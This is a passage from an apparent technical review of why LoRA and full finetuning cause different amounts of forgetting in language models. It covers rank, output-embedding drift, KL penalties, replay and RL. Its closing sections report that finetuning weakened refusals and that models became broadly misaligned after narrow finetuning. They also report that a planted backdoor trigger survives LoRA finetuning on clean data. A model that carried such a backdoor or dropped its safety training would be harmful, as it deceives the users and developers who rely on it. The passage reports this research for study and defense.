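Suppose the old loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction. If a LoRA change has one direction of strength 3 and fifteen of strength 0.5, the curvature formula gives a rise in the old loss of ½ × (9 + 3.75) = 6.4, and the strong direction accounts for 71% of it. If full finetuning changes 2,000 directions by 0.1 each, the old loss rises by ½ × 20 = 10. Full finetuning therefore causes more forgetting, even though scaling down any one of its directions would make no noticeable difference. If the strong LoRA direction grows to 5, however, LoRA raises the old loss by 14.4 and causes more forgetting than full finetuning.

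When the RoBERTa models had learned the new tasks equally well, LoRA generally forgot less than full finetuning, but at high learning rates it had many intruder dimensions and forgot more. Similarly, in a simplified attention model in *The impact of LoRA on Oversmoothing*, a low-rank change can switch from harmless to harmful as its size or the number of layers increases.

Forgetting also depends on LoRA's scale, γ = α/r. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared α = 2r, the setting used in 2024, with a fixed α of 8, which makes γ 64 times smaller at r = 256. Accuracy on the new tasks was about the same, but with α = 8 the models had intruder dimensions at every rank and forgot more. Their weight changes also had a lower effective rank, meaning they were concentrated in fewer directions. This is the opposite of what one would expect if low rank protected against forgetting. A small γ may require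 the thin matrices to grow much further from their starting values, which would favor a few dominant directions, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

LoRA might also influence which features the model uses. *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* reports that LoRA favors features that were common in the pretraining data, while full finetuning favors simple features regardless of the task. Relying on familiar features could disturb old abilities less, although this preference is not a measure of forgetting.

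### Output embeddings of rare tokens

The last matrix in a language model turns its final activations, h, into scores for the next token. It has one row, the output embedding wₜ, for each token t in the vocabulary, and the token's score is the dot product of h and wₜ. Full finetuning trains this matrix, but LoRA normally leaves it frozen. It was frozen in the 2024 LoRA runs, which adapted only the attention and feedforward matrices.

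Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, argue that much of the forgetting in full finetuning happens there, in the rows of tokens that are rare in the new data. If pₜ is the probability the model gives to token t, the gradient for its row is

(pₜ − 1)h if t is the correct next token, and pₜh otherwise

Training moves a token's row toward h whenever the token occurs and away from h at every other position. If a token never occurs, its row only moves away. Each of these steps is tiny because pₜ is tiny, but they nearly always point in the same direction.

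Adam turns this tiny gradient into a large step, because it divides each gradient by its usual size plus a small constant ε, normally 10⁻⁸. If a weight's gradient is a steady 10⁻⁷, each step is 10⁻⁷/(10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁸) = 0.91 times the learning rate, almost as large as for a weight with strong gradients. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the same weight would move by only 0.001 times the learning rate, while a weight with gradients of 10⁻⁵ would still move by 0.09 times.

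To test where forgetting comes from, Han and colleagues trained six models with up to 1.4 billion weights on 40 million tokens of Korean, then repeated the training with different groups of weights frozen, grouped by location and usual gradient size. In five of the models, freezing the output embedding weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean at least as well. The sixth model broke down at its chosen learning rate but showed the same pattern at a lower one. Freezing the input embedding weights with the smallest gradients had almost no effect, because each row changes only when its token occurs, so the rows for absent tokens already keep their old values.

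The layers between the two embeddings also contribute a good deal to forgetting. Freezing the weights with the largest gradients in these layers removed 26% to 57% of the forgetting in the same five models, but it also removed up to 41% of the learning. One can prevent forgetting in the output embeddings without reducing learning.

How much the output matrix contributes to forgetting depends on the new data. Han and colleagues counted how many positions in the old text have a next token that occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new text. For a Pythia model with 410 million weights, the share was 63% for Korean, 56% for code and 34% for mathematics. Forgetting followed the same order, with loss on the old text rising by 0.66 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) after training on Korean, 0.08 after code and 0.04 after mathematics. A higher learning rate somewhat inflated the figure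 for Korean. When the new data was Alpaca's ordinary English instructions, freezing the whole output matrix removed less than 3% of the forgetting in two Pythia models. It removed 12% in a Qwen model, which uses the same matrix for input and output.

### Training the output embeddings alongside LoRA

Han and colleagues then tested LoRA on Korean with the output matrix either frozen or trained. They used r = 16 and the learning rate at which LoRA learned most. The table compares these runs with full finetuning. "Protected" means that they raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output matrix only.

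| Model | Method | Learning rate | Forgetting (nats) | Learning (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Full finetuning | 10⁻⁴ | 0.629 | 0.376 |
| | Full finetuning | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.137 | 0.319 |
| | Full finetuning, output protected | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.042 | 0.320 |
| | LoRA, output frozen | 10⁻³ | 0.121 | 0.233 |
| | LoRA, output trained | 10⁻³ | 2.820 | 0.194 |
| | LoRA, output trained and protected | 10⁻³ | 0.252 | 0.266 |
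| TinyLlama-1.1B | Full finetuning | 10⁻⁴ | 0.355 | 0.446 |
| | Full finetuning, output frozen | 10⁻⁴ | 0.188 | 0.438 |
| | LoRA, output frozen | 10⁻³ | 0.062 | 0.321 |
| | LoRA, output trained | 10⁻³ | 1.018 | 0.319 |

Training the output matrix raised LoRA's forgetting 23-fold in Qwen. Qwen uses the same matrix for input and output, so training the output matrix separately also made the two differ. Forgetting still rose 16-fold in TinyLlama, where the two matrices are separate to begin with.

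These figures overstate the effect at ordinary settings. The learning rate of 10⁻³ suits LoRA's thin matrices, but the output matrix was trained at the same rate, which is ten times the rate at which full finetuning learned best. TinyLlama's full finetuning runs give a fairer estimate. In those runs, freezing the output matrix cut forgetting from 0.355 to 0.188 nats and hardly changed learning. That reduction is 57% of the difference in forgetting between full finetuning and LoRA. The other 43% can't be confidently attributed to low rank, because LoRA also learned about a quarter less than full finetuning did with the output matrix frozen.

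Han and colleagues take one further run as evidence that rank plays a role. They fully finetuned TinyLlama at LoRA's learning rate of 10⁻³, with the output frozen. Forgetting reached 5.13 nats, and the model got worse at Korean. But learning rates for the two methods aren't directly comparable, so the run mainly shows that 10⁻³ is far too high for full finetuning.

Protecting the output matrix was more effective in Qwen than switching to LoRA. Full finetuning at 3 × 10⁻⁵ with a higher ε forgot about a third as much as LoRA and learned 37% more. However, the protection has to operate during training. When Han and colleagues reversed the shared drift of the absent tokens' rows afterward, they undid less than 5% of the forgetting, apparently because the rest of the change in those rows had come to compensate for the drift.

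This could explain part of the 2024 result. Biderman and colleagues trained with LionW, which ignores the size of the gradient, so the drift should be at least as strong as under Adam. Over 4 epochs on Magicoder, a weight that moved in the same direction at every step would have changed by about 0.02, roughly the size of many of the weights. Full finetuning in that study also caused more forgetting when the training data was code than when it was mathematics, as expected from the token counts. But Magicoder contains plenty of English, and no one has reported how many of the words in the retention tests are rare in it. Counting them would require no training, and repeating full finetuning with the output matrix frozen would show whether the drift contributes to forgetting.

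### Freezing layers in BERT

In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) attributes LoRA's protection to frozen weights more generally. Pandey finetuned BERT-base, which has about 110 million weights, on four classification tasks in sequence. LoRA had rank 8 and adapted only the query and value matrices in attention. Over five runs, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full finetuning and 0.6 points with LoRA.

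Final accuracy was nevertheless higher with full finetuning, at 64.5% against 59.5%. Adding back the forgetting implies that accuracy right after training on each task averaged about 79% with full finetuning and about 60% with LoRA. Always giving the more common answer would also score about 60% on these four tasks. The LoRA models had probably learned almost nothing, and so had little to forget. The likely cause is the learning rate, which was 2 × 10⁻⁵ for both methods and is very low for LoRA.

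Pandey also froze different parts of BERT, with three runs per setting:

| What training could change | Share of weights frozen | Average forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Last two layers | 86.5% | 14.8 |
| Last layer | 93.0% | 13.2 |
| Last layer except its attention | 95.1% | 5.2 |
| Classifier only | 99.5% | 3.1 |
| LoRA on the last layer | almost 100% | 2.9 |
| LoRA on all layers | 99.7% | 2.6 |

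Training only a classifier on a frozen model caused about as little forgetting as LoRA, so good retention doesn't require a low-rank update. Pandey reads the sharp drop in forgetting near 95% frozen weights as a sign that freezing is what limits forgetting. But the table doesn't report accuracy on the new tasks, and settings that train fewer weights may have forgotten less because they learned less. The share of frozen weights is also a poor guide to how much of the model can change. For example, LoRA on all layers freezes 99.7% of the weights but still changes what every layer computes.

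Shuttleworth and colleagues got the opposite result from a similar experiment. They trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next task. LoRA and full finetuning did equally well on the first task, but LoRA then lost earlier abilities faster than full finetuning at every rank, and fastest at low ranks. Each task added its own intruder dimensions. The difference in learning is probably the main reason for the opposite results, though merging the updates may matter too. Even in Pandey's setup, LoRA's score on one earlier task fell by 36 to 38 points after training on two more tasks.

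### A full-rank update of the same matrices

Training exactly the matrices that LoRA adapts, but without a limit on rank, can separate the effect of rank from that of location. Loos and Eberle (2026) did this in *KV-Cache Patching* when they finetuned Qwen2.5-7B to always answer in German, though they were studying where the new behavior arises, not forgetting.

A language model stores vectors called keys and values for each token it processes, and attention uses this KV cache when the model generates later tokens. Loos and Eberle gave the finetuned model a cache that the base model had computed for the prompt, and counted how often the finetuned model still answered in German. A high percentage means that the behavior no longer depends on how the finetuned model processes the prompt.

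| Learning rate | Full finetuning | Full-rank update of LoRA's matrices |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0% | 0% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2–6% | 4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 60–62% | 53% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 97% | 99% |

Freezing the embeddings and the other weights that LoRA leaves alone made little difference. LoRA at r = 32 did differ from full finetuning, with 0% German answers at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 64% at 10⁻⁴. But when Loos and Eberle multiplied the learning rates for full finetuning by 7.7, its curve nearly matched LoRA's. For this behavior, the low-rank form mostly changed how far a given learning rate moved the model. Within LoRA, rank had an effect only at the higher of two learning rates. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, the share of German answers rose from 10–17% for ranks up to 8 to 65% at r = 512, while at 10⁻⁵ it was zero for every rank.

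If a similar factor applies elsewhere, LoRA trains much more gently than full finetuning at the same learning rate. Pandey's LoRA learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ would correspond to about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ in full finetuning. The factor is only a rough guide because it comes from one behavior in one model. The small effect of location does not contradict Han and colleagues, because the German experiment did not test whether the model had forgotten anything.

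### What each comparison isolates

| Comparison | Feature it tests | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling down intruders in finished LoRA models | Strong new directions | The whole weight change also gets smaller |
| α = 8 against α = 2r | LoRA's scale | The effective rank changes too |
| Full finetuning of TinyLlama with and without a frozen output matrix | Location | Little, since the learning rate and amount learned were about equal |
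| LoRA with and without a trained output matrix | Location | A learning rate too high for the output matrix |
| LoRA against full finetuning in BERT | None on its own | LoRA learned far less |
| Full-rank update of LoRA's matrices in Qwen | Rank, with location fixed | It measures a new behavior, not forgetting |

The evidence is clearest for the location of the weight changes, at least when the new data has unfamiliar vocabulary. Freezing one matrix removed nearly half of TinyLlama's forgetting and almost none of its learning. Intruder dimensions help explain the forgetting that LoRA causes, but not why it often forgets less than full finetuning. None of these experiments shows that low rank protects old abilities when the location of the changes and the amount learned are the same. A test of this would finetune the same matrices on Magicoder with and without a rank limit, keep the embeddings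 frozen in both cases, and compare retention at equal HumanEval scores over a range of learning rates.

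## Forgetting as change in the model's outputs

If forgetting is defined as change in the model's outputs, a finetuned model that gives exactly the base model's probabilities on every old text has forgotten nothing, however far its weights have moved. Low rank, weight decay, dropout and penalties toward θ₀ all limit or alter how the weights change, so on this view they help only indirectly, by keeping old outputs stable. Penalizing changes in the outputs themselves may work better.

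### KL divergence

At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. If the base model gives token t the probability pₜ and the finetuned model gives it qₜ, then

KL(p‖q) = Σₜ pₜ ln(pₜ / qₜ)

The result is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise. The table shows an example with only three possible tokens.

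| Model | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Finetuned model A | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Finetuned model B | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.61 |

For model A, the sum is 0.5 ln 2 + 0.25 ln 0.5 + 0 = 0.17. Both finetuned models shift about a quarter of the probability from one token to another. Model B's divergence is 3.5 times as large because it almost never produces token 3, which the base model produced a quarter of the time. The divergence also depends on the order of p and q. KL(p‖q), with the base model first, is the forward KL. The reverse KL, KL(q‖p), is only 0.26 for model B.

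A small weight change can shift the outputs more than a large one. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and that on old inputs x₁ = 10, x₂ = 0.1 and s = 0. Raising w₁ by 0.1 raises s by 1 and the probability from 0.5 to 0.73, a KL divergence of 0.12. Raising w₂ by 1, a change ten times as large, raises the probability only to 0.525, a KL divergence of 0.00125. Some large changes have no effect. Doubling every entry of an attention layer's value matrix and halving every entry of the output matrix after it leaves the layer's result the same, but a penalty toward θ₀ would still resist the change.

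For small changes, the average KL on old text is approximately

½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

where F is the full Fisher information. This gives 0.125 and 0.00125 in the example, close to the exact values. EWC, with its diagonal version of F, is therefore a rough way to penalize output change without running the model on old text during finetuning.

### How well different measures predict forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. They compared supervised finetuning, where the model imitates given answers, with reinforcement learning (RL), where the model writes its own answers and training makes the correct ones more likely. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and trained a robot-control model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can.

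One study trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. RL without a KL penalty barely changed the language model's average on six older benchmarks, while supervised finetuning lowered it more and more as the model learned the new task.

RL on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so the team also built a small test case. They pretrained a three-layer network to judge whether a handwritten digit is even or odd and to recognize items of clothing, then finetuned it on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different sets of output probabilities solved the task perfectly. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. Using about 500 runs and checkpoints per method, they fitted a quadratic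 curve predicting forgetting from each candidate measure. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of change from the base model | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Share of output probability that moved | 0.80 |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 0.58 |
| Weight change, squared and weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
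| Activations, squared distance | 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

The size of the weight change thus predicted forgetting much less well than the change in outputs did. Rank could not predict forgetting, because every method produced full-rank changes. The experiment therefore did not test whether limiting rank, as LoRA does, would reduce forgetting.

The Fisher-weighted measure did surprisingly badly, given that it should approximate the change in outputs on the old task. This is probably because the learning rates ranged from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, so the weights in many runs moved too far for the approximation to hold.

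In the language models, forward KL gave an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy. They also tried weight decay in these models, saw no significant effect on the results, and left it at zero. Their finding agrees with the 2024 comparison on Llama-2-7B.

### Why RL changes the outputs less

In RL, the model learns from its own answers, so training mostly shifts probability among answers it already gives. Suppose tokens 1 and 2 in the three-token example are both correct. Dropping token 3 and rescaling the rest gives probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Of all the distributions that are always correct, this one has the lowest reverse KL from the base model, ln(4/3) = 0.29. Fitting a supervised dataset that always gives token 2 as the answer changes the probabilities to 0, 1 and 0, which is also always correct but has a much higher reverse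 KL of ln 4 = 1.39.

Shenfeld and colleagues used this idea to test whether KL matters in itself. In the digit task, they calculated the correct labels that stayed closest to the base network's own probabilities and used them for supervised finetuning. The resulting networks forgot even less than those trained with RL. This is better evidence than a correlation because the team changed how far the outputs had to move. But labels close to the network's existing answers probably also require smaller weight changes, so the test does not fully separate the effect of output change from that of weight change.

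### Limits of the correlation

As with intruder dimensions, a higher learning rate or a longer run could raise both KL and forgetting without one causing the other. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why a large change on the new task should disturb old abilities. Some later work, including *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), assumes the link between KL and forgetting.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a weaker link in Llama and Qwen models in *Retaining by Doing*. The correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, which gives a linear R² of only about 0.27. After training on its own correct MMLU answers, Llama-3.2-1B had a KL of 39 and lost 35 points on other tasks. When it was trained on a larger model's answers instead, its KL was 48 but it lost only 29 points. Some of the scatter may come from the measurement, because they estimated each KL from just 100 examples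 and pooled tasks whose typical values differed greatly.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that models forgot less with RL than with supervised finetuning. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gained 11.1 points with supervised finetuning but lost 38.5 on other tasks, while with RL it gained 14.6 and lost nothing. The training settings may explain part of this gap, since Joshi and colleagues avoided forgetting on the same model and task by changing the learning rate and batch size. Removing the KL penalty from RL made little difference in most of Chen and colleagues' tests. They attribute RL's advantage to training on the model's own recent answers rather than to the penalty. Supervised finetuning also caused much less forgetting when they regenerated the training answers at the start of each epoch.

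A more basic problem is choosing which inputs to measure the change on. When weight decay shrinks a weight that only an old skill uses, the outputs on the new task stay the same, so KL divergence measured on the new task would reflect none of the damage.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that KL should therefore be measured on the old tasks. If answers have at most H tokens and the score ranges over B, they prove that the average score on an old task can change by at most

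B √(H · KL / 2)

where KL is the average per token on that task, with the original model's own answers as the text. For one-token answers scored 0 or 1, a KL of 0.02 limits the loss to 10 percentage points. For 100-token answers, the KL per token must be 0.0002 to give the same guarantee. KL on the new task gives no such guarantee unless the two tasks are similar.

They also found that RL can cause a great deal of forgetting. When they trained models that handle images and text on five recent tasks in turn, including navigation and medical questions, the models' old abilities deteriorated badly. The usual KL penalty, computed on the current task, slowed learning without preventing the forgetting.

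### Holding old predictions fixed

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested the direct remedy. They added a penalty on output changes to the loss on the new data:

L_new(θ) + λ KL(base model‖finetuned model)

The KL divergence is an average over old text, so training to keep it small is a form of replay. However, the model only has to keep its predictions on the old text, not learn it again.

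One study pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of web text and finetuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The KL penalty with λ = 10 gave the least forgetting of any method tested. LoRA learned less than plain full finetuning and forgot more. However, every method used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which is very low for LoRA, so the comparison doesn't show the best LoRA can do.

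The penalty worked as well with text sampled from the base model as with the real pretraining data, which is useful because few developers publish their pretraining data. The team also finetuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer hardware. They generated the old text by giving the original model only the marker that opens a document. A KL penalty on this text removed almost all the forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

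A KL penalty on text from another model's public training data worked equally well, but ordinary next-token training on the same text caused more forgetting than no replay at all. If token 3 comes next in the text, ordinary training raises its probability whatever the base model predicted, while the KL penalty keeps the probabilities at the base model's 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Ordinary training on unfamiliar text can therefore add a second source of drift.

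### A floor set by capacity

Even this penalty can't prevent forgetting if the model has no room for new information. Marek and colleagues cite earlier estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 6 million weights could store 1.5 to 3 megabytes.

They pretrained two models of this size, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000, and finetuned both on Spanish with the KL penalty. The first learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The second got worse at English as it improved at Spanish, and changing λ only shifted the balance between the two. In a related test, small or heavily pretrained models failed to reach the target loss on Spanish within 100 epochs when the penalty was strong.

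Larger models had more capacity and forgot less. Llama-2-7B was pretrained on about 2 trillion tokens, or roughly 290 per weight, which is between the two cases. Marek and colleagues did not measure capacity directly, and apart from the Verilog test, most of their models had 46 million weights or fewer. This makes it hard to say where the floor is for the models people usually finetune.

Replay also let the team train at a high learning rate with little forgetting and finish much sooner. Without replay, a lower rate protected against forgetting but required proportionally more steps.

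### Adding KL and replay to LoRA

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that models finetuned with LoRA alone can forget a lot. They finetuned Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion weights, on 1,000 examples of one of five writing tasks, such as simplifying a text or composing a headline. The LoRA adapters had rank 32 and less than 0.5% as many weights as the base model. They measured retention on the same six benchmarks as Shenfeld and colleagues.

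Their method uses a KL penalty on the new task's text to keep the outputs close to the base model's, and ordinary next-token training on public web text as a substitute for the unavailable pretraining data. The table gives changes in points, averaged over the four model sizes, with seven runs per task and setting.

| Web examples per new example | KL coefficient | Forgetting | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
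| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

With plain LoRA, the smallest model lost 9.3 points and the largest lost 20.9. After finetuning, the 14-billion-weight model scored about 47 on the general benchmarks, slightly below the 1.5-billion-weight model before any finetuning. A weak KL penalty with replay prevented more than four fifths of the average loss without reducing learning. A stronger penalty eliminated the loss but reduced learning by about 40%.

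LoRA also reduces the memory needed for the KL penalty, because switching off the added matrices gives the base model's predictions without loading a second copy of the model.

These runs used LoRA dropout of 0.05, so low rank and mild dropout together did not prevent severe forgetting. The learning rate may have contributed. Riemer and colleagues chose 10⁻⁴ based on early runs with the 3-billion-weight model and used it for all sizes. The models' answers were already fairly close to the reference answers, scoring about 81 on a similarity measure, so a lower learning rate might have gained the same 2.5 points with less forgetting.

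The two replay studies disagree on some points. Ordinary training on substitute web text reduced forgetting for Riemer and colleagues but increased it in the Verilog experiment. Text generated by the model itself worked well for Marek and colleagues, but Riemer and colleagues could not make it varied enough to make a meaningful difference. In both studies, a KL penalty greatly reduced forgetting. Riemer and colleagues computed theirs on the new task, as in the RL runs where it failed. It may have worked for them because their new tasks were ordinary English writing, which is closer to the old data.

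### Lost knowledge and weakened safety training

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024), an early study of LoRA, measured output change and looked at what the models had lost. The study used LoRA with ranks from 8 to 256 to finetune Llama 2 7B chat on recent news articles or on OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers. It measured forgetting by how poorly the finetuned model predicted the base model's next-token choices on encyclopedia text, a measure closely related to KL.

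Forgetting rose almost linearly as the finetuning loss fell, with an R² of 0.945 for OpenOrca and 0.974 for news. Each 0.1 drop in finetuning loss corresponded to a rise in forgetting of about 0.17 for OpenOrca and 0.11 for news. Both quantities also followed power laws in the number of trained weights and the number of steps. Because runs with different ranks fell close to the same line, Kalajdzievski concluded that neither early stopping nor a lower rank could avoid forgetting at a given level of learning. That conclusion applies to plain LoRA with those settings. The relationship no longer held in the later replay experiments, because they added a term for old outputs.

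Changes in a model's outputs can reveal forgetting that its accuracy doesn't show. After 200 steps of finetuning on OpenOrca, a model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had fallen only from 54.1% to 52.0%. But it gave the same answer as the base model on just 67.2% of the questions, because it had lost some correct answers and gained others. Whether this counts as forgetting depends on the purpose, since a developer who only needs overall accuracy may not mind.

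Finetuning also weakened the model's safety training, even at rank 8. Kalajdzievski read the replies to 50 harmful requests. The original model refused 32 of them, the model trained on news refused 24, and the one trained on OpenOrca refused 16. The sample is small and was judged by one person, but every change was from refusal to acceptance, although neither dataset was meant to weaken refusals.

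### Penalties for keeping aligned behavior

Besides weakening refusals, finetuning can make a model give harmful advice on subjects unrelated to its finetuning data. Jan Betley and colleagues found this in 2025 after training a model to write insecure code, and called the effect emergent misalignment. One proposed explanation is that the model forgets its safety training. A low rank does not prevent the effect, since later studies produced it with rank-1 LoRA in only a few layers.

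Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several ways to prevent it. They trained Qwen models on insecure code or on bad legal, medical or security advice, and added one of these defenses:

- a KL penalty toward the original model on the training data
- a penalty on the squared distance between the two models' internal activations
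- harmless instruction data mixed into the training set
- a push toward malicious behavior during training only, through the activations or the prompt, so that the weights have less reason to move that way

The KL penalty was quite effective against broad misalignment, but it interfered with learning when the new task required very different behavior, as in an invented form of arithmetic. This is expected, because a penalty computed on the new data limits useful and harmful changes alike.

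Selected harmless data gave the best results overall. Random examples protected the model only moderately and made its replies less coherent. Kaczér and colleagues therefore scored each example by the relative gap in loss between misaligned models and an aligned one:

(L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

where ε is a small constant. An example with a loss of 1.0 in the misaligned models and 0.5 in the aligned one scores about 1, while one with equal losses scores 0. High-scoring examples are those that a misaligned model predicts poorly, so they work directly against the unwanted change. The team also removed refusals, which otherwise dominated the selection and made replies less coherent.

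The study did not include a penalty on weight distance, and one might not work well. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Anna Soligo and colleagues that becoming broadly misaligned takes a smaller weight change than learning only the narrow bad behavior. A penalty that pulls the weights toward θ₀ might therefore favor the broad change. The KL penalty also has a weakness, since the same researchers found that misalignment returned after very little further training without it.

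### Unwanted behavior that survives finetuning

Staying close to the base model is a disadvantage if the base model has a hidden flaw. Someone who releases a model can plant a backdoor, an unwanted response that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* compares LoRA with full finetuning when such models are trained on clean data. LoRA mostly left the backdoor in place, while full finetuning often weakened it. On one of the three tasks, neither method removed it.

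The paper attributes LoRA's failure mainly to the small size and unhelpful direction of its weight changes. The models were classifiers, some of them much smaller than current language models, so the results may not carry over to models that write long answers. Still, clean data does not contain the trigger, so finetuning on it does not directly train the model to change its response to the trigger, and a method that changes the model less is more likely to preserve that response. Replay with a KL penalty could have the same drawback, because it rewards the model for reproducing the base model's outputs whether or not they are desirable. A developer who doesn't trust the base model therefore needs to test separately for unwanted behavior, even if the finetuned model scores well on retention tests.
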